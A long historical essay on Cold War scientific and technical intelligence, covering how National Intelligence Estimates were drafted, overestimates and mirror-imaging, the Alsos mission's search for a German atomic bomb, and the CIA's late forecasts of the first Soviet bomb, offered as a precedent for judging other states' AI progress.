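# Cold War intelligence on Soviet weapons as a precedent for monitoring AI

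## Scientific and technical intelligence, and how estimates are made

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to decide what weapons to build before knowing what the other was building, because turning a bomber or missile design into a working force takes years. They risked having no response ready if they waited for proof of a new weapon, or spending heavily to counter one that nobody was making if they moved early. Both therefore employed analysts to judge, from incomplete evidence, how far the other's weapons had progressed.

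American analysts began this work in 1943 by studying a possible German atomic bomb. After the war they turned to Soviet atomic bombs, long-range bombers, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which can reach the other superpower's territory from home soil) and missile defenses. Some of their estimates were far too high and others too low, and both kinds of error affected budgets and weapons programs.

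Scientific and technical intelligence is the collection and analysis of information on a foreign state's research, weapons development and technical capacity. The article *Scientific and technical intelligence* in the online encyclopedia Citizendium also includes how the state manufactures its weapons. Manufacturing matters here because many Cold War disputes were more about how many weapons the Soviet Union would make, and how soon, than about whether it could make one at all.

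The Soviet Union was an unusually hard country to study. According to a CIA history of the estimates on Soviet strategic forces, the police presence made spying on military targets difficult, and bases, deployed weapons and arms factories were almost invisible to outsiders except on occasions that the Soviet authorities controlled, such as the May Day parade. Analysts had five main types of source, each with its own blind spot:

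- Agents and defectors can report things that no camera records, such as a decision or a failed test, but most of them know only their own corner of a program, and some invent or mislead.
- Intercepted signals include messages and also telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. Telemetry can reveal how a missile performs, but not how many the rival will order.
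- Photographs, whether from the ground or from aircraft and satellites (overhead reconnaissance), let analysts count large objects in the open. They do not show what is under a roof, or what lay outside the frame.
- Physical samples, such as radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, can prove that an event took place and tell chemists something about the device. They leave open how many more devices exist.
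- Published science shows who works on a subject and how well. It tends to dry up when the work becomes secret, and a gap in the journals can have other causes.

A signature is an observable trace of a weapons program, such as radioactive dust or a launch pad. Finding one is strong evidence that the program exists, but a failed search is much harder to interpret, since there may be no program or the analysts may have looked in the wrong place.

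### The making of a National Intelligence Estimate

In Washington the most authoritative product of this work was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal judgment on a foreign question agreed by the intelligence agencies, with dissents in footnotes. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced it in late 1950. He had just become Director of Central Intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and presided over the other agencies, after the CIA failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War. The agencies approved more than a thousand NIEs over the next seventeen years, according to Keith Clark's *Notes on Estimating*.

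Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, chaired the Board of National Estimates, the small CIA body in charge of the drafting, from 1952 to 1967. His essays in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994) give the fullest account of the procedure. Requests for estimates usually came from the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. The Board then wrote terms of reference, a list of the questions the estimate should address, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. The State Department, the armed services and other agencies sent in written contributions on their specialties, and CIA staff turned these into a draft with short conclusions at the front. Representatives of the agencies argued over the draft paragraph by paragraph, and then the heads of the agencies met under the Director to approve it. An ordinary estimate took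 six to eight weeks. The big estimates of Soviet forces often took six to eight months and had to be ready by November or December, in time for the American budget.

The finished estimate belonged to the Director, and the other agency heads could not outvote him even if they all disagreed. Each could concur or write a footnote. Kent recalls that representatives of three agencies who held the same view demanded that it go into the text and the Board's view into the footnote. The Board refused. A reader who skipped the footnotes of an NIE could therefore miss the opinion of most of the agencies. Kent nevertheless thought the footnotes indispensable, because without them the agencies would either have compromised on platitudes or have revolted against the system. The arrangement has lasted, and *Intelligence Estimates* (2010), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a similar sequence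 of terms of reference, draft, coordination and dissent.

Kent recalled no dispute that arose because one side had evidence the other lacked. The agencies saw the same material and judged it differently. But some dissents seemed to him to be motivated by the dissenting service's budget for that year. When the US Air Force hoped for money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, it would dissent from any remark that the Soviets had little interest in such a project. Kent conceded that inferring a budget motive was perhaps unfair. He was also a party to these arguments, which grew into a long quarrel over which agency should judge Soviet weapons. The problem is called politicization, which occurs when the conclusion that officials or agencies want shapes an intelligence judgment or how it is used.

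Vague wording also caused trouble, though unintentionally. In 1951 an NIE called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent's fellow Board members had all approved the phrase, but he then asked them what odds they had meant by it. One said about 80 to 20 in favor of an attack, another said 20 to 80, and the rest gave odds in between.

### Four claims that an estimate can make

Kent wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know." He pictured an estimate as a pyramid, with facts at the base and the analyst reasoning upward from them to a conclusion at the top. Photographs may show that a new aircraft is a bomber and not a transport, while its range, speed and bomb load are inferences higher up the pyramid. Kent also described a dishonest version, in which the writer starts with the conclusion and works downward, looking for facts to support it.

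An intelligence estimate can make claims about four things: what the rival has now, what it could build, what it will probably build, and why. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960 that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, covers all four for Soviet ICBMs.

The estimate put the Soviet force at "a few—say 10" operational missiles at the start of 1960, but acknowledged that analysts could not positively identify one operational launching site outside the known test range. It then outlined three illustrative programs that the Soviets could carry out, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The agencies disagreed about which was probable. The Director chose 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, while the State Department and two Pentagon offices placed themselves between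 400 and 700. The main text stated that the Soviets wanted ICBMs chiefly to deter an attack and to strike first or strike back if deterrence failed, but acknowledged that this motive implied no particular number. In a footnote, the Air Force said that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to coerce the United States or destroy it.

The highest forecast was more than three times the lowest. The difference came from indirect evidence and opinions about Soviet motives, not from sightings of missiles. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates.

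Analysts distinguish a rival's capabilities, meaning what it has and could build, from its intentions, meaning what it will build and why. Abbot Smith, a colleague of Kent's, explained in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* why analysts were more comfortable with capabilities. A statement of what a country can do rests on physical limits, which someone can check, whereas a statement of what it will do is partly prophecy. But analysts can't avoid judging intentions entirely, because any large country can do a vast number of things, most of them absurd, and leaving out the absurd ones is already a judgment about intention. Smith advised giving policymakers a handful of serious alternatives, with the reasons for thinking each more or less likely.

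He also separated gross capability, what a state could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, what it could do against the opposition it would meet. If a writer says only that the Soviet army is capable of "overrunning" Europe, the reader can't know which kind the writer means. NIEs mostly estimated gross capability where American forces were involved, because the military regarded comparisons with its own forces as its own business. The Congressional Research Service (2008) still described NIEs as studies of foreign developments that do not directly compare American and foreign forces. Readers could therefore see Soviet figures grow from year to year without American figures to compare them with.

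### Overestimates, underestimates and what they cost

An overestimate predicts that a rival will have more weapons, better ones or earlier ones than it turns out to have. An underestimate does the reverse, so a forecast that puts a rival's first bomb several years too late is an underestimate even if it doesn't predict how many bombs the rival will have. Estimates are hard to check. Kent's office spent almost three years comparing old estimates with later events, and often had only a newer estimate to compare an old one with.

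The most obvious cost of an overestimate is money. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a January 1966 memorandum on strategic forces, the armed services proposed $50.5 billion in programs over five years and the Secretary of Defense recommended $27.3 billion. Differing views of the Soviet threat may not explain the whole gap, but sums of this size were at stake when officials argued about what the threat required.

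An overestimate may also do harm by provoking a response from the rival. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, argued in a 1967 speech that a build-up by either side, or even the realistic prospect of one, sets off a reaction by the other (excerpts reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). In a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, he observed that each side seemed to regard the other's forces as a possible first-strike threat, and he read the Soviet move to hardened, dispersed missile silos as a response to that fear. If he was right, an overestimate can help create the threat it describes. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) disputes this account of the arms race. On that view, the harm from an overestimate is mostly waste.

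An underestimate can leave a country surprised and without time to catch up. In the extreme case, a rival gains the power to destroy the country's retaliatory forces in a first strike, and the country can no longer deter an attack. McNamara said the United States must never allow this. Kent's worst failure was an underestimate. In September 1962 his Board judged that placing nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice. On 14 October a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites. The Director, John McCone, had pressed for the flights because he distrusted his analysts' judgment. The Board's mistake was about Soviet intentions, since nobody had doubted that the Soviet Union could ship missiles to Cuba.

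Preparing too little looks worse to officials than preparing too much, because it may lead to a disaster on their watch, whereas they can always say that excessive preparations kept the peace.

### Worst-case assessment and mirror-imaging

That imbalance encourages planning against the most that a rival could have. McNamara defended the practice in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967): "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". This is sound engineering for a force that must survive any attack, provided that the worst case stays separate from the estimate. McNamara's Pentagon kept the two separate for a time. In the mid-1960s the Soviets deployed ICBMs in hardened silos faster than the previous year's NIE had forecast. The margin in the American program covered the error because, as McNamara told the president in another draft memorandum, the deployment was no faster than the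 "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based that program.

Readers can mistake the upper limit for a description of the actual force. Suppose that analysts find a factory with enough floor space and machine tools to make 100 missiles a year, but know nothing about its orders. The rival government has ordered only 30 for the year, its engineers will use 10 in test flights, and its army has launchers for only 8 of the remaining 20. The analysts correctly report a capacity of 100 a year. An official shortens this to "up to 100 missiles by next year". A speechwriter drops the "up to", and the legislature hears of a force of 100, more than twelve times the number of missiles ready to fire.

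The upper limit is also less likely than it looks, because it requires the rival's factory to run at full capacity, the engineers to use up almost no missiles in tests, and the builders to finish a launcher for every missile. If each of these had one chance in four, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 64.

In practice, estimates did not always separate the upper limit from the forecast. An NIE of March 1956, reproduced in the CIA history, defined Soviet "gross capabilities" as the "probable maximum" scale of attack, which combines the two. Its foreword warned that the Soviet Union could acquire these forces, and probably would by 1959, but that the drafters could not say with confidence that it would have them. In the 1960 estimate, the Army intelligence chief who had complained of overestimation wrote that the Soviets had only an emergency ability to launch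 a few ICBMs, but that it was "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that an operational force existed.

When analysts know a rival's production capacity but not the size of its force, they often estimate the force by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the rival will follow their own side's path, pace or reasoning. The analysts in the example might expect the factory to run at full speed because their own air force would run it that way. But the rival may have built it large for a later model, or may be short of engines. Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to underestimate a rival. Kent recalled that for some years the US Air Force would have objected to any suggestion that the Soviets were considering mobile ICBMs, because it had decided that missiles on railway cars were impractical. In the Cuban case, Kent's Board expected Soviet leaders to weigh the risks much as it did.

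The two habits can also combine. The Pentagon memorandum of January 1966 examined threats greater than those in the NIEs, citing as one reason that the Soviets might duplicate recent American technical progress. That is a reasonable way to test American forces, but because it starts from American engineering, it provides little evidence of what Soviet engineers were doing.

Officials and scholars now use the Cold War cases to think about how one state might judge another's progress in artificial intelligence. The comparison can be no more reliable than the history it draws on, so each case first needs to be judged on its own, by what evidence the analysts had and how they interpreted it.

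## The Alsos mission and the German bomb that did not exist, 1943–45

The first foreign weapons program that American analysts tried to judge in this way was Germany's. From 1942 until the last weeks of the war in Europe, members of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, tried to find out how close Germany was to having one. Most of them believed Germany was ahead, but it had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war. The Allies became sure of this only after the Alsos mission of soldiers and scientists followed their armies into Europe and seized German papers, laboratories and physicists.

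### Why Germany seemed to be ahead

Otto Hahn's team in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, in December 1938. A fission bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and there were two known ways to get it. One was to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, which takes an enormous plant. The other was to build a reactor, where a slower chain reaction turns some of the uranium into plutonium. The reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons, and heavy water is a good one.

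*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes why the Americans worried about a German bomb in 1942. Werner Heisenberg, whom they considered the obvious person to lead any German project, had toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down every post his friends offered him, and gone home. The German army had since captured Europe's only working heavy-water plant, at Vemork in Norway, and a large stock of uranium ore in Belgium. American scientists' estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to three years.

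This was good evidence of what Germany could do. To estimate when Germany might do it, the scientists relied on the timetable of their own project. Harold Urey, the discoverer of heavy water, reasoned in June 1942 that the Germans had started a year before the Americans, who would need two years to build a separation plant, so the Allies should assume that a German plant would be running by the summer of 1943. Arthur Compton, who led much of the American research, warned that if the Germans knew what he knew about plutonium, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

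In the same month, according to Houghton, the German uranium committee concluded that separating isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the decision less exactly, to the end of 1942 or earlier. Research continued on a small scale. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on all its nuclear research during the war, and perhaps 200 to 300 million on rockets.

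German scientists understood the basic idea of a bomb. German Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that one would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about right (Alex Wellerstein, *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, 2016). Officials judged that the attempt was not worth the risk and expense. Historians still disagree about why, though very few accept that Heisenberg sabotaged the work. Wellerstein, a historian, thinks the American decision is the one that needs explaining, since the United States committed a huge industrial effort on the basis of an uncertain forecast and only just finished before the war ended. If he is right, the Americans were mirror-imaging when they assumed that any capable country would make the same unusual choice they had.

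### Looking for the program from a distance

Much of the early evidence was rumor. In June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard passed on a story, brought out of Switzerland by a German physicist's son, that the Germans had a chain reaction going. Six weeks later Compton wrote of "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, quite possibly the same story. He warned that Germany might within months drop bombs that scattered radioactive material. Some scientists were so sure of an attack on Chicago at Christmas that they sent their families to the country. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

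Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, searched more systematically. A plant that made bomb material would need a great deal of electricity and cooling water, so he looked for places in Germany with unexplained new power supplies. By late September he had given up. The known additions to Germany's power stations were too small to indicate such a plant, but the existing grid had enough electricity to supply one, so his failure to find a plant was almost no evidence that there wasn't one. In December he told the Secretary of War and other leaders that "almost no real information is available", and repeated the guess that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

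In September 1943 General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, put all atomic intelligence under General Leslie Groves, who already ran the Manhattan Project. Groves's officers listed German physicists and their addresses, checked refineries and laboratories one by one, and measured the ore piles outside the Joachimsthal uranium mine in aerial photographs taken on successive days. This work was much better organized than earlier efforts, and Alsos later used it to decide where to go, but it did not settle whether a German bomb program existed.

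One reason is that the Americans treated silence as evidence of a bomb program. News of German rockets leaked out, partly because people could see the test flights, but almost nothing leaked about uranium. According to Houghton, American analysts took this to mean that the uranium work was so important that the Germans were guarding it more closely. Yet prominent German scientists were still publishing on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors had closed to publication. The analysts decided that this was a trick to make the Allies think Germany had lost interest. If both secrecy and openness count as signs of a bomb program, nothing Germany published or withheld could have counted against one.

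Groves and his advisers knew about mirror-imaging, and worried that the Germans might find a method unlike their own. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, said that the Germans might separate isotopes in a "kitchen sink". But this worry only added ways Germany could be ahead. It made the failure to find a factory even less reassuring, and did not raise the possibility that the Germans had chosen not to build one.

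The most promising remote tests were designed to detect the products of a working reactor. In September 1943 Oppenheimer suggested measuring the radioactivity of rivers a few miles below any suspicious plant, since a large reactor might discharge its cooling water there. This required people on the spot. When Allied armies reached the Rhine in the autumn of 1944, Alsos sent water samples from the river for analysis, and the chemists found no sign of a reactor. The physicist Luis Alvarez devised a way to test the air for xenon-133, a radioactive gas produced by fission. The gas hardly reacts with anything, so it escapes when workers dissolve reactor fuel to extract plutonium. American aircraft collected air over Germany that autumn, and the laboratory found no xenon from fission in it.

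These results were stronger evidence than Bush's search, because a large plutonium program would probably have left traces. Groves thought plutonium was Germany's best route to a bomb, so the results bore on the case he feared most. But half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and the wind disperses the rest, so a clean sample reveals little about what happened a month earlier or about places where no aircraft flew downwind. A separation plant produces no xenon, because no chain reaction takes place in it. Neither test would have detected an unfinished reactor or a small experiment. A negative result could therefore make a large working reactor unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a bomb.

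Germany's interest in heavy water was the one strong sign of a bomb program, and the Allies acted on it. Norwegian commandos blew up the concentration cells at Vemork in February 1943, and about 140 American bombers attacked the site in November. In February 1944 a Norwegian agent sank the ferry that was carrying the remaining heavy water toward Germany, and 26 people drowned. The Germans did want the heavy water for a reactor, but the Allies wrongly inferred a bomb program from a reactor experiment.

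### Alsos in Italy, France and Germany

John Lansdale, who ran security and intelligence for Groves, concluded in mid-1943 that the only way to be reasonably certain about the German bomb program was to send investigators in with the front-line troops, before retreating Germans burned the papers or Allied soldiers looted them. Marshall received the formal proposal that September. To hide the mission's purpose, the planners assigned it to study every field of enemy military science. Someone in Army intelligence named it Alsos, Greek for "grove". Groves was appalled but kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

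Colonel Boris Pash, a counterintelligence officer, commanded the mission. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg since 1925, later became its scientific chief. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) describes how the scientists decided which people and places mattered, while the soldiers captured them and kept them safe for questioning. The soldiers often worked ahead of the front line, so their superiors told them nothing about the Manhattan Project that they could give away under interrogation.

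The first team, which included four scientists, gathered in Algiers in December 1943 and went on to Italy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the Italian physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick said they had done no atomic work for Germany and guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years. Their guess was encouraging, but neither man had been inside the German program.

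The mission learned more in France, from August 1944. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory the Germans had used during the occupation, told the team he believed they had made little progress. His questioners did not entirely trust him. The names he gave of Germans who had worked in his laboratory, including Kurt Diebner and Walther Bothe, were more useful, because the team could trace these men. Alsos also found part of the missing Belgian ore, near Antwerp and in the south of France.

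Clues from France and the Netherlands led the mission to the university at Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading physicists. French troops took the city in November 1944. Pash rounded up physicists there who were disguised as medics, according to Big Think, and HistoryNet reports that they would not talk. But they had left their papers behind, and after reading them Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. He later called the evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test.

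The papers could settle the question that tests of river water and rumors had left open, because they recorded the state of the work itself. A country has to solve the problems of a first reactor before it can make plutonium by the kilogram, so leading physicists who were still struggling with those problems could not be close to a plutonium bomb. The physicists had also written the papers for colleagues and had no reason to mislead the Allies. And the papers showed who was working on what, and where, so the team could check them against evidence from other laboratories. A very suspicious reader could still imagine a second program hidden even from these men, and the mission had to go into Germany to rule that out.

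The Alsos mission entered Germany in February 1945. Documents had repeatedly mentioned Hechingen, a small town in the southwest, in the planned French occupation zone, so an American force cut across in front of the French army and took it in April. At nearby Haigerloch the team found the reactor experiment, took it apart, and dug up its uranium cubes from a field. The reactor had been too small to sustain a chain reaction. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the captured physicists, told the team that the research records were in a sealed drum in the cesspool behind his house. Pash caught Heisenberg in the Bavarian Alps at the start of May.

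The British held ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, a country house full of hidden microphones. The recordings show that they were surprised in August that the Americans had built a bomb so quickly, which is hard to reconcile with later suggestions that Germany came close. A fission bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and Alsos found neither a plant that could have enriched enough uranium nor a reactor that could have made plutonium. This also counts against the allegation by some writers that Diebner's group tested a nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945.

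Goudsmit thought speed had been essential because it let his team reach papers before anyone could remove them and witnesses before they could prepare a story. He reported that most of the scientific information was negative. These negative findings came from the places where a bomb program would have had to be, unlike those from Bush's failed search for power supplies.

### When the Allies knew, and what they did about it

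Writers disagree by almost three years about when the Allies knew there was no German bomb. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) gives the earliest date, arguing that Britain knew by the summer of 1942 and did not share the information. A source at Vemork had reported that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, a Berlin research institute and a Leipzig factory, which suggests small-scale experiments. But heavy water is needed for only one kind of reactor and not for a separation plant, so the report could not show whether Germany was also enriching uranium, and it gave the British, at most, good grounds for doubt.

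Preston (2017), by contrast, holds that the Allies did not know until shortly before Germany surrendered. Groves's behavior partly supports this. In April 1945, five months after Strasbourg, Lansdale's men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. Groves then wrote to Marshall that while the ore was hidden under enemy control "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing atomic weapons, and that its capture seemed to remove that possibility definitely.

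Wellerstein thinks the Allies learned only gradually that Germany had no bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's summary of his essay. That seems the best reading, partly because the people involved wanted different degrees of certainty. Goudsmit wanted to know whether Germany was likely to have a bomb soon, and the Strasbourg papers were enough to answer that. Groves wanted to rule out even a small chance of one, which meant finding the ore.

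The finding did not stop the American project, whose leaders were by then considering Japan as a target. At a meeting in May 1943, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), planners chose the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific as the first target, partly because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Wellerstein describes a gradual shift in the project's purpose, from deterring a German bomb to building a weapon for first use.

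Many of the scientists had not followed this shift. One of them, quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*, recalled that "all of our concentration was on Germany". Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned theirs, but hardly anyone followed him. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whom Heisenberg had visited in 1941, reached the Allied project in late 1943. Wellerstein doubts that even a plain statement from Heisenberg would have changed much by then, because the project had too much momentum and few people would have believed the statement without proof. Better intelligence would more plausibly have mattered in the summer of 1942, before large-scale construction began, though the Americans might well have wanted the bomb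 anyway.

The new purpose of Alsos was to keep German uranium and expertise from the Soviet Union. In March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because it lay in the planned Soviet zone. The Soviets still took other German scientists home with them.

American intelligence thus got the right answer about Germany, but by a method that requires winning a war. For more than two years before Alsos reached Strasbourg, some of the best physicists in the world had tried to judge the German program from outside, and their estimates were badly wrong. American analysts would soon sample the air again, this time for traces of a Soviet bomb, but they could not expect to follow an army into Soviet laboratories to check their conclusions.

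## Forecasting the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–49

American analysts had feared a German bomb that did not exist, but they underestimated the Soviet program, expecting its first bomb almost four years later than it came.

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical branch of the organization that became the CIA in 1947, was responsible for forecasting the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts, starting with a single paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. The drafters warned that looking ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

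| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | None given, but some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The original range was off by only four months. The forecasts had become "more precise but less accurate", as Steury puts it, because by 1948 the analysts had replaced the range with a single most probable date that was 46 months too late.

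New evidence does not explain the change. In its 1948 memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA told President Harry Truman that nothing it had learned since December required it to change its argument. It still could not determine how far the Soviets had got, and had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. It did report that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may have been true, but Stalin's impatience was weak evidence that the program was slow.

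In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. He explained that the analysts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used the estimates and wanted to be safe. Even with this assumption, the earliest date they gave for a Soviet bomb was about ten months after the first Soviet test.

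Giving two dates also made the forecast easier to defend. In October 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the Director of Central Intelligence, told a congressional committee that the error was only a few months, which was roughly right if one counted from the earliest date. According to Burr (2009), the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

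Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did somewhat better. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, 16 months after the actual first test. Like the Americans, it relied mainly on a supposed shortage of uranium. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because, as Arneson noted, the two countries had worked out the figures for Soviet ore production and stocks together, though American law kept them from sharing the calculation of how many bombs the uranium could yield.

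### A timetable from America and a ceiling from geology

The analysts' method is clearest in a report of 1 June 1947. They believed that the Soviets had made enough uranium metal for, at most, a very small reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The analysts concluded that if the Soviets continued at the American pace, they could not have a bomb before January 1950. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, in July 1945, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950.

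Steury argues that American experience was the wrong basis for a timetable, because it left out the advantages the Soviets had: published American information, spies, German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb could be made to work. For estimating the earliest date, though, the American timetable was remarkably good. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts had that interval right, but their date was too late because they thought the reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947. The match in intervals was probably partly luck, since the Soviet advantages may have just offset poorer ore and a war-damaged economy.

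To move from the earliest date of mid-1950 to a most probable date of mid-1953, the analysts had to assume that the Soviets would be three years slower than the Americans. Steury attributes much of this assumption to faith in Western controls on uranium and equipment. According to a March 1948 report, for example, Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Many officials also doubted that science could flourish under Stalin. This low opinion of the Soviets made the most probable date less accurate than the earliest date, which came from mirror-imaging.

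Uranium supply seemed to set a firm limit on the Soviet bomb program. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, and with Britain it had quickly gained control of foreign sources. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. In June 1947, analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in reserves.

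Even if these figures had been right, the uranium supply would have limited the number of Soviet bombs much more than the date of the first. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls in his memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that American planners assumed a large reactor held about 100 tons of uranium and that each ton yielded 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 20 to 40 kilograms per filling. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, so one filling was enough for at least three bombs, and the oxide in hand was enough for four fillings. When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in July 1948, it also raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to build but left the probable date of the first at mid-1953.

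The figures were also far too low. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. The analysts did know about the mines in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, but in July 1949 they expected the Soviets to exhaust them in about a year. According to *Wismut region, Germany*, annual production in the Ore Mountains of Saxony rose from 145 tons in 1947 to more than 1,000 tons by 1950. *From the history of Saxon-Thuringian uranium mining*, by the mining company Wismut, puts total deliveries to the Soviet Union at 216,350 tons, almost a hundred times the reserves that the Americans had assumed for the entire Soviet program. The analysts had treated prewar surveys as a measure of what was in the ground, although hardly anyone had a reason to look for uranium before the war.

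### The Bitterfeld calcium

The analysts had evidence that their uranium figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, told the Americans in Berlin that the town's former I. G. Farben works had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt recalls this as the lead he and his colleagues had been waiting for. During the war a German company had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and Nikolaus Riehl, the head of its research team, was now working for the Soviets.

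By mid-January 1947 the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to make it purer. During the war the Bitterfeld plant had made about 5 tons of calcium metal a month, mostly for radio tubes and only 95 percent pure. That is a better comparison than American production. Steury overstates the contrast by describing 30 tons as the amount the plant was shipping and comparing it with total American production of 3 to 5 tons a year. Lowenhaupt gives 30 tons as the Soviet requirement, and the American figure as output for non-atomic uses only.

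The calcium's purity was at least as revealing as its quantity. Boron and cadmium absorb neutrons, so even traces of them in the calcium could spoil the uranium for use in a reactor. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of either. The analysts checked with German and American manufacturers and found no ordinary industry that needed so much calcium this pure.

They could also work out how much uranium the calcium would produce. In theory a ton of calcium can free almost three tons of uranium from its compounds. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, uses a more practical ratio of two to one, so 30 tons of calcium a month would be enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The 514 tons of oxide that the Soviets supposedly already had contained about 435 tons of uranium. At 60 tons a month they would have used it up in a little over seven months, and the 2,200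 tons of reserves in another three years or so. A government with so little ore would hardly have planned to use it all up in less than four years.

According to the June 1947 report, Soviet calcium orders implied two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but the estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. Either the Soviets had ordered far more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the Americans believed. The analysts kept the reserve figure and concluded that the program was not going well. Lowenhaupt calls this "hubris", because nobody considered that the Soviets knew how much ore they had and were planning accordingly.

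Some caution was reasonable in early 1947, because an order for calcium shows how much uranium a government hopes to process, and the government may be years from processing that much. But the evidence soon became stronger. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had flown to Moscow for a job interview, reported that Riehl was producing uranium on a large scale at Elektrostal, a town east of the city. British intelligence had learned that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore was going there from Czechoslovakia every ten days. In July 1947 an agent at Bitterfeld obtained shipping papers for three carloads of calcium bound for Elektrostal. By the end of the year an American laboratory had tested samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for making reactor fuel.

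The analysts kept relying on the ore figures despite all this. In mid-1949 they calculated that the Soviets had received enough distilled calcium for 1,500 tons of uranium. From the ore, they estimated a probable 850 tons and a maximum of 1,320. They again used the ore estimate, and assumed one large reactor although the calcium figure suggested two.

Trusting the calcium figures might not have corrected the date. The quantities indicated how large a program the Soviets were planning, but little about when they would finish. Their first plutonium reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, well below the 250 that the analysts assumed, although the Soviets soon added others. A change in the specifications was the better clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits derived from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts guessed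 that Soviet physicists had been experimenting with a partial model of a reactor, but the physicists had started up a complete reactor at Christmas. If the analysts had guessed this and added the 31 months that the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test, they would have forecast a Soviet test in the summer of 1949.

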